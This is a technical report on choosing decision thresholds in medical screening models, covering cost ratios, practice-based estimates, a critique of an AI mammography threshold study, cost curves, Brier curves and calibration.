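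Participants chose between a standard scan and a hypothetical enhanced one. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and had a specificity of 95%. The enhanced scan found 95% of cancers, but its specificity varied between questions and went as low as 10%. The cost ratio is calculated from the largest drop in specificity that a participant would accept in exchange for finding more cancers.

At a prevalence of 0.2%, 5,000 people include 10 with cancer, so the enhanced scan finds one more. The median participant would accept 2,250 extra false alarms for it. The median was 1,250 among professionals and 4,250 among patients, and 4,250 was the highest number on offer. For polyps, with an assumed prevalence of 25%, the overall median was only 6. (That figure applies the fall in specificity to everyone screened; counting only people without polyps gives 4.5.)

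The participants probably hadn't worked out what the larger numbers meant. The presentation for patients gave the risk of bowel perforation from colonoscopy as 1 in 500. At that rate, 4,250 needless colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for one extra cancer found. A ratio of 4,250 would also make the standard scan worse than sending everyone straight to colonoscopy, if colonoscopy found every cancer. Among 5,000 people, the scan misses 1.5 cancers and causes about 250 false alarms, for a total cost equal to about 6,600 false alarms. Colonoscopy for everyone would cost 4,990.

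A quarter of participants, nearly all of them patients, would accept even the largest number of false alarms offered. This group was larger at first, but about a third of its original members changed their minds after seeing extra slides about the harms. The exact ratios are therefore not very reliable, but their order is more believable. Both groups put far more weight on a missed cancer than on a missed polyp, and patients put more weight on either than professionals did. Boone and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer.

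Boone and colleagues leave open whose cost ratio should count, because professionals understand the tests better but patients undergo them and society pays. Wynants and colleagues hold that patients' views ultimately matter more. Vickers and colleagues think a research study needs only a plausible range of thresholds, which investigators can set without consulting patients directly.

### Inferring the ratio from practice

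A third approach starts from decisions that radiologists already make. The prevalence and the slope of the ROC curve at the best cut-off determine R. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) estimated R this way, using data from a large American trial and assuming that its radiologists were already operating at the best cut-off. Their estimates ranged from 66 to 227, depending on choices such as the probability model and the time allowed for verifying a diagnosis. They preferred 162 (±14%), which corresponds to a threshold of 0.6%.

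*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar estimate for Europe, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram and recall rates are lower. It uses published data on how many cancers radiologists find at different recall rates. At a recall rate of 3.2%, finding one more cancer took about 112 more recalls, 111 of them false alarms, so R = 111.

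Both estimates depend on the assumption that current practice is right. If American radiologists recalled too many women for fear of lawsuits, for example, the method would produce a higher ratio, which would then appear to justify the recalls.

Fan and colleagues used the European ratio to judge a Norwegian simulation in which software removed the least suspicious mammograms before any radiologist saw them. Removing the least suspicious 70% lowered the share of women recalled from 3.2% to 1.2% and the share with a cancer found from 0.61% to 0.53%. Per 10,000 women, this meant 192 fewer false alarms and 8 more missed cancers, or 24 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed. At R = 111 this is a bad trade, although the calculation leaves out the radiologists' time.

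*An Equivalent Relative Utility Metric for Evaluating Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2010) proposes reporting this kind of break-even ratio. People who disagree about R can then compare two options by checking only whether their own R is above or below 24.

### Building the ratio from health outcomes

Health economists often measure harm in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, a German modelling study, subtracts 0.0075 QALYs for having a mammogram and 0.01, representing five weeks of reduced quality of life, for a positive result. Only the second figure belongs in C_FP, because a woman has the mammogram whatever the result.

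In the model, life with stage I cancer is valued at 0.846 of normal in the first year and 0.980 afterwards for women aged 40 to 69. The figures for stage II are 0.753 and 0.905. If a miss lets a cancer progress from stage I to stage II and the woman lives for ten more years, she loses about 0.77 QALYs, 77 times the harm of a positive result. This is a rough calculation, and counting deaths caused by the delay would raise the ratio.

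The cost ratio would be lower if the harm from a false alarm lasted longer. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a Canadian review, estimates that knowing about a false-positive result may reduce quality of life by 0.03 to 0.04. The ratio would fall from 77 to about 22 if that loss lasted a year, and to about 7 if it lasted three years.

The next table converts the main published estimates into thresholds.

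| Basis of the estimate | Decision | Cost ratio R | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in several countries | Advanced ovarian surgery | 1.5–19 | 5–40% |
| Urologist's reasoning | Prostate biopsy | 4–19 | 5–20% |
| British referral guidance | Urgent cancer referral | 32 | 3% |
| European practice | Recall after a mammogram | 111 | 0.9% |
| American practice | Recall after a mammogram | 162 | 0.6% |
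| Survey of women | False-positive mammogram | 500 | 0.2% |
| Experiment with professionals | Colonoscopy to find cancer | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Experiment with patients | Colonoscopy to find cancer | 4,250 | 0.02% |

Surgery does more harm than a recall, so the ratios for ovarian tumours should be lower than those for mammography. This difference in harm cannot explain the gap between 111 and 500, since all three mammography figures concern much the same decision.

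### Why the ratio is hard to fix in screening

A screening flag leads to a work-up, and a true positive has value only if the work-up finds the disease. If finding a cancer is worth 10 units and a biopsy does 1 unit of harm, flagging a person with cancer brings a net gain of 9, so C_FN is 9 and the threshold is 10%. If the biopsy misses one cancer in five, the average gain before subtracting the biopsy's harm drops from 10 to 8, which lowers C_FN to 7 and raises the threshold to 12.5%.

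Finding a cancer early does not always change the outcome. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues, 2015) reports reductions in breast cancer deaths of about 15–25% in randomised trials and 13–17% in pooled observational studies. Most women who would have died of breast cancer without screening therefore still die of it with screening, so setting C_FN equal to the whole harm of a fatal cancer would overstate it.

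Overdiagnosis lowers C_FN further. It is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime. In a table of outcomes it looks like a success, but the patient gets the harm of treatment without the benefit. Suppose that finding a dangerous cancer is worth 9 false alarms, that 30% of the cancers found are harmless, and that needless treatment is as bad as 4 false alarms. The average value of a true positive is then

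0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.1

and the threshold rises from 10% to 16%. In the invented population, this would move the best cut-off from A–B to A. In practice the 30% would be uncertain, because doctors treat most of the cancers they find and so cannot observe which ones would have stayed harmless.

Costs also differ between people, as in prostate biopsy. Millard and colleagues assume that a younger man loses more years of life to a missed cancer, while the risk of complications from a biopsy rises with age. Modelling suggests that overdiagnosis is more common in older men. C_FN therefore falls with age and C_FP rises, and both changes raise the threshold.

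In an invented example, early detection is worth 57 weeks of healthy life to a man of 55 and 24 weeks to a man of 75, while a needless biopsy takes away 3 weeks from the younger man and 4 from the older. The ratios of benefit to harm are 19 and 6, which give risk thresholds of 5% and 14%. At a 10% risk of cancer, only the younger man should have the biopsy. Millard and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on whether age-specific thresholds work better than a single one.

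*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* reports counts for a model that combines MRI with PSA. Compared with a fixed PSA-based rule, a threshold of 25% avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers, while a threshold of 30% avoided 65 but missed six more. Going from 25% to 30% therefore avoids 21 more biopsies, 15 of them needless, and misses six cancers, which is 2.5 needless biopsies avoided per missed cancer. The paper suggests that a higher threshold may suit men with other serious illnesses or a limited life expectancy. A threshold of 30% is too high for anyone who thinks a delayed diagnosis is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

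### Ratios hidden in common rules

Many studies use a statistical or practical rule to set the threshold and don't state a cost ratio. That threshold is still best only for certain ratios, as in the example of the invented population.

| Rule | Cut-off selected | Ratios for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | No one | Below 1.5 |
| Highest Youden's index | A–D | 32 to 499 |
| At least 90% sensitivity, with the fewest false alarms | A–D | 32 to 499 |
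| 500 follow-up places | A–B | 5.7 to 11.5 |

Maximising accuracy is equivalent to setting R = 1, and maximising Youden's index is equivalent to setting R = (1 − π)/π, which is 49 here. The ratio implied by the index can be close to a sensible one by chance. Prevalence in the American mammography data was 0.59%, which implies a ratio of about 168, close to the 162 that Abbey and colleagues had estimated. At a prevalence of 2.9%, the implied ratio would be only 33.

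Van Calster and colleagues find no basis in decision analysis for requiring a sensitivity of at least 90%, though they accept that it seems reasonable at first. Their objection is that the rule can lead to very different thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity. In the invented population, raising the target from 90% to 95% would mean flagging everyone, which would add 7,485 false alarms to find 15 more cases. If the disease were ten times rarer and the model's error rates stayed the same, the 90% rule would still select A–D, but that cut-off would be best only for cost ratios between about 330 and 5,100.

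Researchers still use these rules. *Development and validation of a multimodal predictive model*, a paper on thyroid nodules, gives thresholds of 0.32 from Youden's index, 0.33 for "high sensitivity" and 0.70 for "high specificity". The "high sensitivity" threshold is higher than the Youden threshold and caught slightly fewer cancers in the training data (91% against 93%). If the scores are calibrated, using the 0.70 threshold means counting a false alarm as more than twice as bad as a missed cancer, and few patients would agree with that.

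When follow-up places are limited, capacity sets the cut-off, and the cost ratio can only be inferred afterwards. A clinic with 500 places can take groups A and B, which implies a ratio between 5.7 and 11.5. With 1,000 places it could also take group C, and the implied ratio would rise to between 11.5 and 32, even if nobody had changed their mind about the harm of a missed case. A stated ratio is still useful to such a clinic because managers can use it to compare the loss from limited capacity with the price of more places. If R is 19, for example, having 500 places instead of 1,000 raises the expected cost from 2,000 to 2,300 false-alarm units.

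In their June 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call on authors to state the trade-offs behind a model and how these influenced the choice of threshold.

### A study of AI mammography thresholds

In *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) looked for an alternative to Youden's index for three AI services that read mammograms in Moscow. They used examinations from 663,606 women and tested seven versions of the software. For one version, Youden's index gave a threshold of 0.79, with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.84. Their method gave a threshold of 0.35, with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.48. The abstract mentions a threefold reduction in false-positive rates, but the results show an increase, from 16% to 52% for this version.

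Pamova and colleagues based their method on net benefit, which is normally true positives minus false positives, with the false positives weighted by the cost ratio. They replaced this with two formulas. One subtracts true negatives from true positives, and the other subtracts false negatives from false positives, which treats false positives as a benefit. Their threshold is the score at which the two curves cross. The weights vary along the curves, and they never specify how much worse a false negative is than a false positive.

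All seven versions had a specificity between 0.48 and 0.51, while their sensitivities ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. The method seems to produce a specificity near one half regardless of how good the software is. A threshold based on the harm of each error would have varied more.

The new threshold could still be a good one. Radiologists had reported suspicious findings in 2.9% of the women, or about 293 in 10,000. Lowering the threshold from 0.79 to 0.35 finds 56 more of these and causes about 3,500 more false alarms, or 63 per extra finding. Flagging everyone would find the remaining 26, with 177 more false alarms for each. Of these three options, 0.35 is the best if R is between 63 and 177, a range that includes both practice-based ratios for mammography, 111 and 162. The same method does worse on an earlier version of this software, where it gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of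 0.49. Flagging everyone would then cause only 81 more false alarms per extra finding, so at R = 111 the threshold is too high.

These figures overstate the benefit of the lower threshold because they count suspicious findings as cancers. The study took its diagnoses from radiologists' reports and counted categories 4 to 6 on the standard BI-RADS scale as disease. If a third of the women in those categories had cancer, lowering the threshold would cause about 190 false alarms per extra cancer found, which is higher than both practice-based ratios.

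Pamova and colleagues defend their choice partly on financial grounds. They put the cost of a false positive at up to 4,886 roubles, but this includes the screening, which every woman has anyway. The follow-up alone costs 1,929 roubles. Treatment costs 305,131 roubles at stage 1, 425,564 at stage 2 and 553,038 at stage 3. Missing a stage 1 cancer therefore costs an extra 120,433 roubles if it reaches stage 2, or 247,907 if it reaches stage 3, which is about 62 or 129 times the cost of the follow-up. If every finding is a cancer, the lower threshold roughly breaks even financially at the first ratio and is clearly better at the second.

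The answer also depends on what a flag leads to. At 0.35 the software flags about 53% of women, whereas English breast screening recalls about 4%, so the threshold cannot be defended as a rule for recall. Pamova and colleagues propose using the software as the first of two readers, before a radiologist. A false alarm might then take only a little of the radiologist's attention, and 63 of them per extra finding would be easy to accept. But if a false alarm takes so little attention, R could well be above 177, in which case it would be better for the radiologist to examine every mammogram as though the software had flagged it.

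## How a cost curve is drawn and read

The best cut-off depends on the cost ratio and the prevalence, and the people who build a model often know neither. Drummond and Holte report in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (2000) that they faced this problem with software for finding oil spills in radar images. Spills were rare, and their share in the test batches was unlikely to match their share in real use. The two researchers also thought each user should decide how many false alarms to accept for each spill found. They first turned to ROC curves but sometimes found them hard to interpret. An ROC plot might show which of two models was better, but it did not readily show by how much, or for which costs and prevalences. They therefore designed the cost curve, which shows a model's expected cost directly for every combination of prevalence and cost ratio.

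### The two axes

Prevalence and cost ratio have to share one horizontal axis, so Drummond and Holte combine them in a single number called the probability cost:

PC(+) = π × C_FN / [π × C_FN + (1 − π) × C_FP]

PC(+) is the share of the total harm that would come from missed cases if a model got every person wrong. In the invented population at R = 9, missing all 200 cases would do as much harm as 1,800 false alarms, and flagging all 9,800 healthy people would add 9,800 false alarms. PC(+) is therefore 1,800 / 11,600, or 0.155. When PC(+) is 0, only false alarms matter, and when it is 1, only missed cases do.

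The prevalence in this formula is the prevalence where the model will be used, which may differ from the share of cases in the test data. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2006) give the example of a standard DNA dataset in which half the sequences are positive, although the ratio in real DNA is about 1 to 20.

The vertical axis is the normalised expected cost, which is the expected cost divided by its largest possible value. That largest value, π × C_FN + (1 − π) × C_FP, is the cost of getting everyone wrong, and it is also the denominator of PC(+). Dividing by it gives

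normalised expected cost = (1 − TPR) × PC(+) + FPR × (1 − PC(+))

The normalised cost is a weighted average of the miss rate (1 − TPR) and the false-positive rate. For the cut-off A–B at R = 9, it is 0.5 × 0.155 + 0.041 × 0.845 = 0.112. The table of totals gives the same result, 1,300 / 11,600 = 0.112. If the two errors are equally bad, PC(+) is the prevalence and the normalised cost is the share of people the model misclassifies.

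### Drawing the lines

For any one cut-off, the miss rate and the false-positive rate are constants, so the formula describes a straight line, called the cut-off's cost line. It runs from the false-positive rate on the left edge of the graph to the miss rate on the right edge. The table gives both ends of each line for the invented population, and the range over which that line is the lowest.

| Groups flagged | Left end (false-positive rate) | Right end (miss rate) | Lowest when PC(+) is | Cost ratio R at 2% prevalence |
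|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 1 | below 0.030 | below 1.5 |
| A | 0.006 | 0.80 | 0.030–0.104 | 1.5–5.7 |
| A–B | 0.041 | 0.50 | 0.104–0.190 | 5.7–11.5 |
| A–C | 0.088 | 0.30 | 0.190–0.398 | 11.5–32.3 |
| A–D | 0.236 | 0.075 | 0.398–0.911 | 32.3–499 |
| Everyone | 1 | 0 | above 0.911 | above 499 |

The two diagonals show the strategies that need no model. The line for flagging no one rises from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the line for flagging everyone falls from the top left to the bottom right. They cross at a height of 0.5. A cut-off is useful only where its line runs below both diagonals.

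The lower-envelope cost curve follows whichever line is lowest at each point. In the invented population, it starts at a height of 0 on the left, bends at five corners with heights of 0.030, 0.088, 0.128, 0.172 and 0.089, and returns to 0 on the right. The model's normalised cost therefore never exceeds 0.172 when the best cut-off is used at each point.

### Reading the curve

For a particular programme, the lowest line above its PC(+) on the horizontal axis gives the lowest expected cost. At a PC(+) of 0.155, that line is A–B, at 0.112. Flagging no one costs 0.155 and flagging everyone costs 0.845, so the model's cost is 0.043 (28%) lower than that of flagging no one, the better of the two simple strategies.

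Some users prefer to plot that percentage directly. Holte and Drummond's *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves* describes a Canadian project on testing shipping containers for fumigants, in which Hoshino and colleagues drew "improvement curves". These have the same horizontal axis as cost curves, but their height is the percentage of the existing policy's cost that a model would save. Managers could use them to judge the likely gain without knowing the exact cost of a test.

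Each corner marks a value of PC(+) at which the best cut-off changes, so a user only needs to know which side of a corner their value falls on. Holte and Drummond report a study of landslide models in which one model had the lowest expected cost when PC(+) was below 0.8 and another had the lowest above it. A planner who knew only that PC(+) was below 0.8 could still choose between them.

Suppose a screening committee puts R between 9 and 19 and prevalence between 1% and 3%. PC(+) could then be anywhere from 0.083 to 0.370. Three different cut-offs are best in parts of that interval. The expected cost of A–B is at most 27% above the envelope, at the right end of the interval, whereas that of A–C is 46% above it at the left end. A committee that wanted to keep its largest percentage excess as small as possible would choose A–B. This assumes that the model's two error rates stay the same when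 prevalence changes, a condition that Drummond and Holte attach to both cost curves and ROC curves.

Drummond and Holte call the interval in which a model beats both diagonals its operating range. The invented model's operating range is 0.030 to 0.911 when all its cut-offs are available. If a supplier fixed the cut-off at A–B, the range would shrink to 0.075–0.657, which corresponds to cost ratios from 4 to 94 at 2% prevalence.

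Heights at different horizontal positions on the graph are harder to compare. The best normalised cost is lower at R = 499 (0.089) than at R = 9 (0.112), but the total harm is higher, at 9,800 false-alarm units compared with 1,300. This happens because the normalised cost is the total harm divided by the cost of getting everyone wrong, which grows even faster than the total harm. Drummond and Holte warn that a cost curve gives no information about absolute cost unless the reader knows the sizes of the two costs as well as their ratio.

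### Points, lines and the convex hull

A cut-off is a point on an ROC plot and a line on a cost plot. The reverse also holds: a straight line on the ROC plot, with slope S, becomes a single point on the cost plot, at

PC(+) = 1 / (1 + S)

A line in ROC space becomes a point on the cost plot, with a height of PC(+) × (1 − the true-positive rate at which the line meets the vertical axis). The ROC line through A and A–B has a slope of 8.6 and meets the axis at 0.147, so it becomes the point at PC(+) = 0.104 with a height of 0.088. The best cut-off changes from A to A–B at this corner. The two cut-offs' cost lines cross there because all points on an iso-performance line have the same expected cost under one set of conditions.

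Drummond and Holte call this correspondence point-line duality. It turns the slope of an ROC curve, which is hard to judge by eye, into a position on an axis, which is easy to read. They think this is perhaps the main advantage of cost curves.

Duality also explains why a cut-off whose ROC point lies below the convex hull never reaches the envelope. The hull is the shape of a string stretched over the top of all the points in an ROC plot, from "flag no one" at the bottom left to "flag everyone" at the top right. Provost and Fawcett use it to discard classifiers, because only points on the hull can have the lowest expected cost.

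Suppose a new blood test finds 55% of cases and flags 6% of healthy people. It catches more cases than A–B and causes fewer false alarms than A–C, so neither beats it on both measures. But the new test has a lower expected cost than A–B only when PC(+) is above 0.28, and a lower expected cost than A–C only when PC(+) is below 0.16. No value meets both conditions, so at least one of the two existing cut-offs always has a lower expected cost than the new test.

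On the ROC plot, the blood test lies just under the hull, which reaches a true-positive rate of 58% at the test's false-positive rate. A programme could reach 58% by flagging groups A and B plus a random 41% of group C. Random flagging would be undesirable in a clinic, and it is unnecessary because the cost line for this mixed strategy lies between those of A–B and A–C, so it is never lower than both.

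The envelope therefore contains less information than the full set of lines. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) point out in *Technical Note* that it corresponds to the convex hull of the ROC curve, not to the curve itself. If the ROC curve has a dent, perhaps because the model ranks some middling patients in the wrong order, the dent shows up in the individual cost lines but not in the envelope.

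### A simpler axis when prevalence is known

A programme that serves one population may know its prevalence well and be unsure only about the costs. It can then use the normalised false-positive cost, c, as the horizontal axis. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Brier Curves*, set out this version alongside the original. They keep prevalence constant and scale the two costs so that they always add up to 2. In the notation used here, C_FP is 2c and C_FN is 2(1 − c), which gives

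cost = 2 × [(1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR) + c × (1 − π) × FPR]

Because the costs total 2, each equals 1 when c is 0.5, so the height there is the ordinary error rate. Each cut-off is again a straight line, from 2π × (1 − TPR) on the left to 2(1 − π) × FPR on the right. For A–B the line runs from 0.02 to 0.08, and its height at c = 0.10 is 0.026. That height and the normalised cost of 0.112 both represent 1,300 false-alarm units, on different scales.

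The corners of this envelope are at 0.002, 0.03, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.40. These are the risk scores of the five groups, as expected when the best threshold equals c.

Millard and colleagues prefer this version for clinical models. They assume that the test data have the same prevalence as the population where the model will be used, which is reasonable if, for example, both come from the same country's health records. This version is also easier to explain, because c depends only on a judgement about harm and decision curves plot net benefit against it.

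PC(+) is the better axis when one graph has to cover several populations, such as age groups or countries with different prevalences, or when the test data contain a far higher proportion of people with the disease than the clinic will see. Suppose researchers test the invented model on 200 people with the disease and 200 without it. On average, this sampling doesn't move the cost lines on a PC(+) graph, because each end of a line depends on only one of the two groups. On a graph with c as the axis, the lines would be wrong unless the researchers used the real prevalence instead of the sample's 50%.

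PC(+) also makes the graph easier to read when a disease is rare. In the invented population, cost ratios from 9 to 499 occupy only the first tenth of the c axis, and the line for flagging everyone climbs to 1.96, so the region of interest is confined to the bottom left corner unless the graph is magnified. On the PC(+) axis, the same ratios extend from 0.155 to 0.911.

The two axes, c and PC(+), are easy to confuse. In the invented population at R = 9, c is 0.10 and PC(+) is 0.155, and the decision threshold for calibrated scores is c. A clinic that used 0.155 as its threshold would leave out group B, whose risk is 15%, and its total cost would rise from 1,300 to 1,500. At R = 7 both happen to equal 0.125, so someone who checked the conversion only there would not notice the mistake.

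The axes also run in opposite directions. As missed cases become more serious, PC(+) rises and c falls. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define their cost proportion as the missed-case share of the two costs, so their 0.9 is 0.10 here. Millard and colleagues use the same convention as this report. Both groups call PC(+) "skew".

### Earlier graphs

Cost curves had a medical predecessor. Hilden and Glasziou (1996), in *Regret graphs, diagnostic uncertainty and Youden's index*, drew "tent graphs" of expected regret against the probability of disease. Regret is the difference between the outcome of the action taken and the outcome of the best action in hindsight. The probability of disease, on the horizontal axis, can represent a doctor's uncertainty about a single patient. The graph shows the range of probabilities in which a diagnostic test is worth doing. Drummond and Holte note that the user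 must know both costs exactly, and that a patient with different costs needs a different graph.

Hilden and Glasziou also found that Youden's index has a clinical meaning, as the largest proportional reduction in expected regret that a test can achieve. On a cost curve, this reduction occurs under the peak of the tent, where PC(+) is 0.5. There, A–D lowers the cost from 0.5 to 0.156, a fall of 69%, which matches its Youden index of 0.69. At R = 9, however, A–D is worse than flagging no one.

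Adams and Hand (1999) came close to the modern cost curve. According to Drummond and Holte, they considered plotting differences in loss against the normalised cost ratio but rejected the idea because the ratio alone does not determine the size of the loss. They instead used an index that shows which classifier is better at each ratio, but not by how much. Dividing the loss by the largest possible cost solves this problem, because misclassification costs of 2 and 1 then give the same height on the curve as costs of 20 and 10.

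### Are cost curves better than ROC curves?

In their 2006 paper, Drummond and Holte claim that cost curves are superior to ROC curves "for most purposes", arguing mainly from worked examples and not from experiments with readers. The dispute is about convenience, because an ROC plot in principle already contains the numbers. They credit Peter Flach with a way to read normalised cost from an ROC plot. The reader draws the iso-performance line through the chosen point, finds where it meets the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and measures the horizontal distance from there to the vertical axis. For A–B at R = 9, that distance is 0.112. But the line must be redrawn for every new cost ratio or prevalence.

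Their best evidence concerns models that are worse than using no model. For one set of classifiers, a rough reading of the ROC curve suggested an operating range of 0.05 to 0.94, while the cost curve gave 0.14 to 0.85. They also approximately repeated a published experiment on sonar data that had compared methods at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. With one of those methods, the classifiers beat the diagonals only between 0.28 and 0.75. The ratios of 5 and 10 fell outside that range, so nobody should use those classifiers at those ratios.

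Holte and Drummond cite Jiang, Cukic and Menzies, who used cost curves to study software that predicts which program modules contain faults. The software often barely outperformed the trivial strategies of flagging every module or none, especially when one type of error was much more serious than the other. This matters for screening because, when prevalence is low, flagging no one is hard to beat unless missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm.

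Cost curves also show the size of a difference between models more clearly than ROC curves do, because the vertical gap between two cost curves is the difference in normalised cost. A gap between two ROC curves has no fixed meaning. In the invented population at R = 9, lowering the false-positive rate by 2 percentage points lowers normalised cost as much as raising sensitivity by 11 points, yet the first improvement would look much smaller on an ROC plot. Two cost curves cross at the conditions where the better model changes, but the point where two ROC curves cross generally does not mark those conditions and can mislead readers.

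Cost curves also make it easier to average a model's results across several samples, as researchers often do, whereas there is no agreed way to average ROC curves. Drummond and Holte consider two test results, one with a false-positive rate of 4% and a true-positive rate of 40%, the other with 30% and 80%. When PC(+) is 0.394, both have a normalised cost of 0.261, so their average should also be 0.261. Averaging the true-positive rates of the two ROC curves at each false-positive rate produces a curve whose best point has a normalised cost of 0.307, about 18% too high. Averaging the heights of the cost curves gives the correct value because those heights are the normalised costs.

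Drummond and Holte draw confidence bands for a cost line using the bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary by drawing many new samples from the existing data. Their example has 20 positive cases and 10 negative ones. They redraw the results within each group, keeping the totals at 20 and 10, and plot a new cost line each time. After 100 repetitions, the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest lines at each value of PC(+) mark a 90% band, though they recommend at least 500 repetitions.

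If the invented population were a study sample, a normal approximation would put the 90% band for A–B at 0.038 to 0.044 on the left edge, 0.103 to 0.122 at R = 9, and 0.44 to 0.56 on the right edge. The band widens to the right because the false-positive rate is estimated from 9,800 people without the disease and the miss rate from only 200 with it. A large screening study can therefore provide very little information about the cost of a cut-off when missed cases dominate, unless it includes many people with the disease. A band around an ROC curve reflects the same uncertainty, but the reader would have to convert it into cost.

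One option can be reliably better than another even when their bands overlap. In the same sample at R = 9, the 90% interval is about 1,190 to 1,410 false-alarm units for A–B and about 1,290 to 1,510 for A–C. These intervals overlap widely, but both cut-offs treat most people identically, so they share much of the random variation. The difference between them is 100 units, with a 90% interval of roughly 10 to 190, which excludes zero. Drummond and Holte resample each person together with the results from both models, then draw a band around the difference. The graph then shows the values of PC(+) at which one model is reliably better.

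Where a cost curve is flat, one cut-off is best throughout the interval, and its miss rate equals its false-positive rate. On an ROC plot, this appears as a sharp corner on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Holte and Drummond describe a study of soft-tissue tumours by Juntu and colleagues, in which one classifier's cost curve was flat from 0.2 to 0.75. Juntu and colleagues concluded that the classifier was insensitive to changes in prevalence or costs, but harm can change even when the normalised cost is constant. Holte and Drummond add that the ROC curves do not reveal this insensitivity at all, which goes too far because the corner is visible.

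Drummond and Holte themselves list tasks for which ROC curves are better. ROC curves suit a programme that only needs to rank people. They are also easier to read when a model has many cut-offs, since hundreds of crossing lines on a cost graph are harder to tell apart than hundreds of points on an ROC graph. Holte and Drummond mention a signal-detection project that needed both graphs because it required a very low false-positive rate and a true-positive rate of at least 50%, and also had to consider a cost ratio.

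They also prefer ROC curves when follow-up places are limited. On an ROC plot the limit is a sloping line, but on a cost plot it is a point outside the normal range of PC(+), sometimes far outside. This is less of a problem for a rare disease. In the invented population, a limit of 500 places becomes a point at −0.02, just beyond the left edge, and the line for A–B passes through it.

Despite these advantages, few papers have used cost curves to evaluate health prediction models, according to Millard and colleagues. They cite only two, a paper on stroke and the tumour study by Juntu and colleagues.

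Unlike the individual lines, the lower envelope can understate a model's expected cost. Its height at each point is the cost of the best cut-off there, and researchers usually pick that cut-off using the same data from which they draw the curve, so some cut-offs will look best partly by luck. Drummond and Holte therefore call for further testing on fresh data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also consider the envelope too optimistic about how people use a model, because a clinic seldom knows which threshold will be best for its next patients. They propose the Brier curve instead, which sets the threshold equal to c, as if the model's scores were accurate probabilities.

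## When scores are miscalibrated or prevalence changes

A programme that has chosen a cost ratio can set its threshold in two ways. It can use the formula t = c, which at R = 9 means flagging everyone who scores 10% or more, or it can search data on people with known diagnoses for the cut-off with the lowest total cost. The formula needs no such data, but it works only if a score of 10% means a 10% risk. The search works with any score that ranks people sensibly, even Transpara's grades from 1 to 10, but the result depends on who was in the data.

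If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the formula and the search give the same threshold. Otherwise, the thresholds can differ. The Brier curve shows the expected cost at each value of c when the threshold comes from the formula, and the lower envelope shows it when the threshold comes from the search. Both curves consist of pieces of the same cost lines, so the Brier curve can touch the envelope but never fall below it.

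The gap between the curves is the extra cost of using miscalibrated scores as if they were risks. Millard and colleagues call the area between them calibration loss. (The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the scores.)

The Brier curve can also jump, which the envelope never does. As c rises past a group's score, the model stops flagging that group and the curve switches to another cost line. The two lines cross where c equals the group's true risk, so the curve has no jump if the score equals that risk, but jumps if the score is too high or too low.

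### Doubling every score

Suppose a faulty version of the invented model doubles every score, so that groups A to E score 80%, 30%, 16%, 6% and 0.4%. The ROC curve, the AUC and the envelope stay the same, so checking only those would miss the fault. The table gives the two curves on the scale where the costs sum to 2.

| Cost ratio R | c | Best cut-off | Cut-off at t = c with doubled scores | Envelope | Brier curve |
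|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | No one | A | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.20 | A | A–B | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| 9 | 0.10 | A–B | A–C | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 19 | 0.05 | A–C | A–D | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 49 | 0.02 | A–D | A–D | 0.012 | 0.012 |

At R = 9, the model flags group C because it now scores the group's risk at 16%, when the true risk is 8%. This raises the cost from 0.026 to 0.028, or from 1,300 to 1,400 false-alarm units. The cost rises more at R = 19, by 30%, because the faulty scores lead the model to flag the 1,500 people in group D.

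At R = 49 the doubling does no harm, because no group's score crosses the 2% threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a programme with one fixed cost ratio only needs scores on the correct side of its threshold, even if they are otherwise badly wrong. If the programme is still debating its ratio, it needs accurate scores over the whole range under debate.

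Miscalibration can be far worse than this. Millard and colleagues simulate 10,000 people, 20% of whom have the disease. Scores centre on 0.4 for healthy people and 0.6 for people with the disease, both with a standard deviation of 0.12. The model ranks people well, with an AUC of about 0.88. Nearly all its scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are not risks. For example, a person who scores 0.44 has a risk of about 10%. At R = 9, a threshold of 0.10 would flag more than 99% of the healthy people and cost about 80 false-alarm units per 100 people, the same as flagging everyone. A threshold of 0.44 would cost about 46.

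The method used to set the threshold can change which model is better. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) compares a decision tree with naive Bayes, a simple model that often gives distorted probabilities. Naive Bayes ranked the test cases better, with an AUC of 0.79 against the tree's 0.67. Under the formula, though, its cost averaged 0.33 over all values of c, against 0.23 for the tree. With the best threshold at every c, naive Bayes averaged 0.10 and the tree 0.21. The tree was therefore the better choice for use with the formula, unless the naive Bayes scores were corrected first.

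### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the scores by replacing each one with an estimate of the actual risk, normally without changing how people rank. Millard and colleagues suggest two standard methods.

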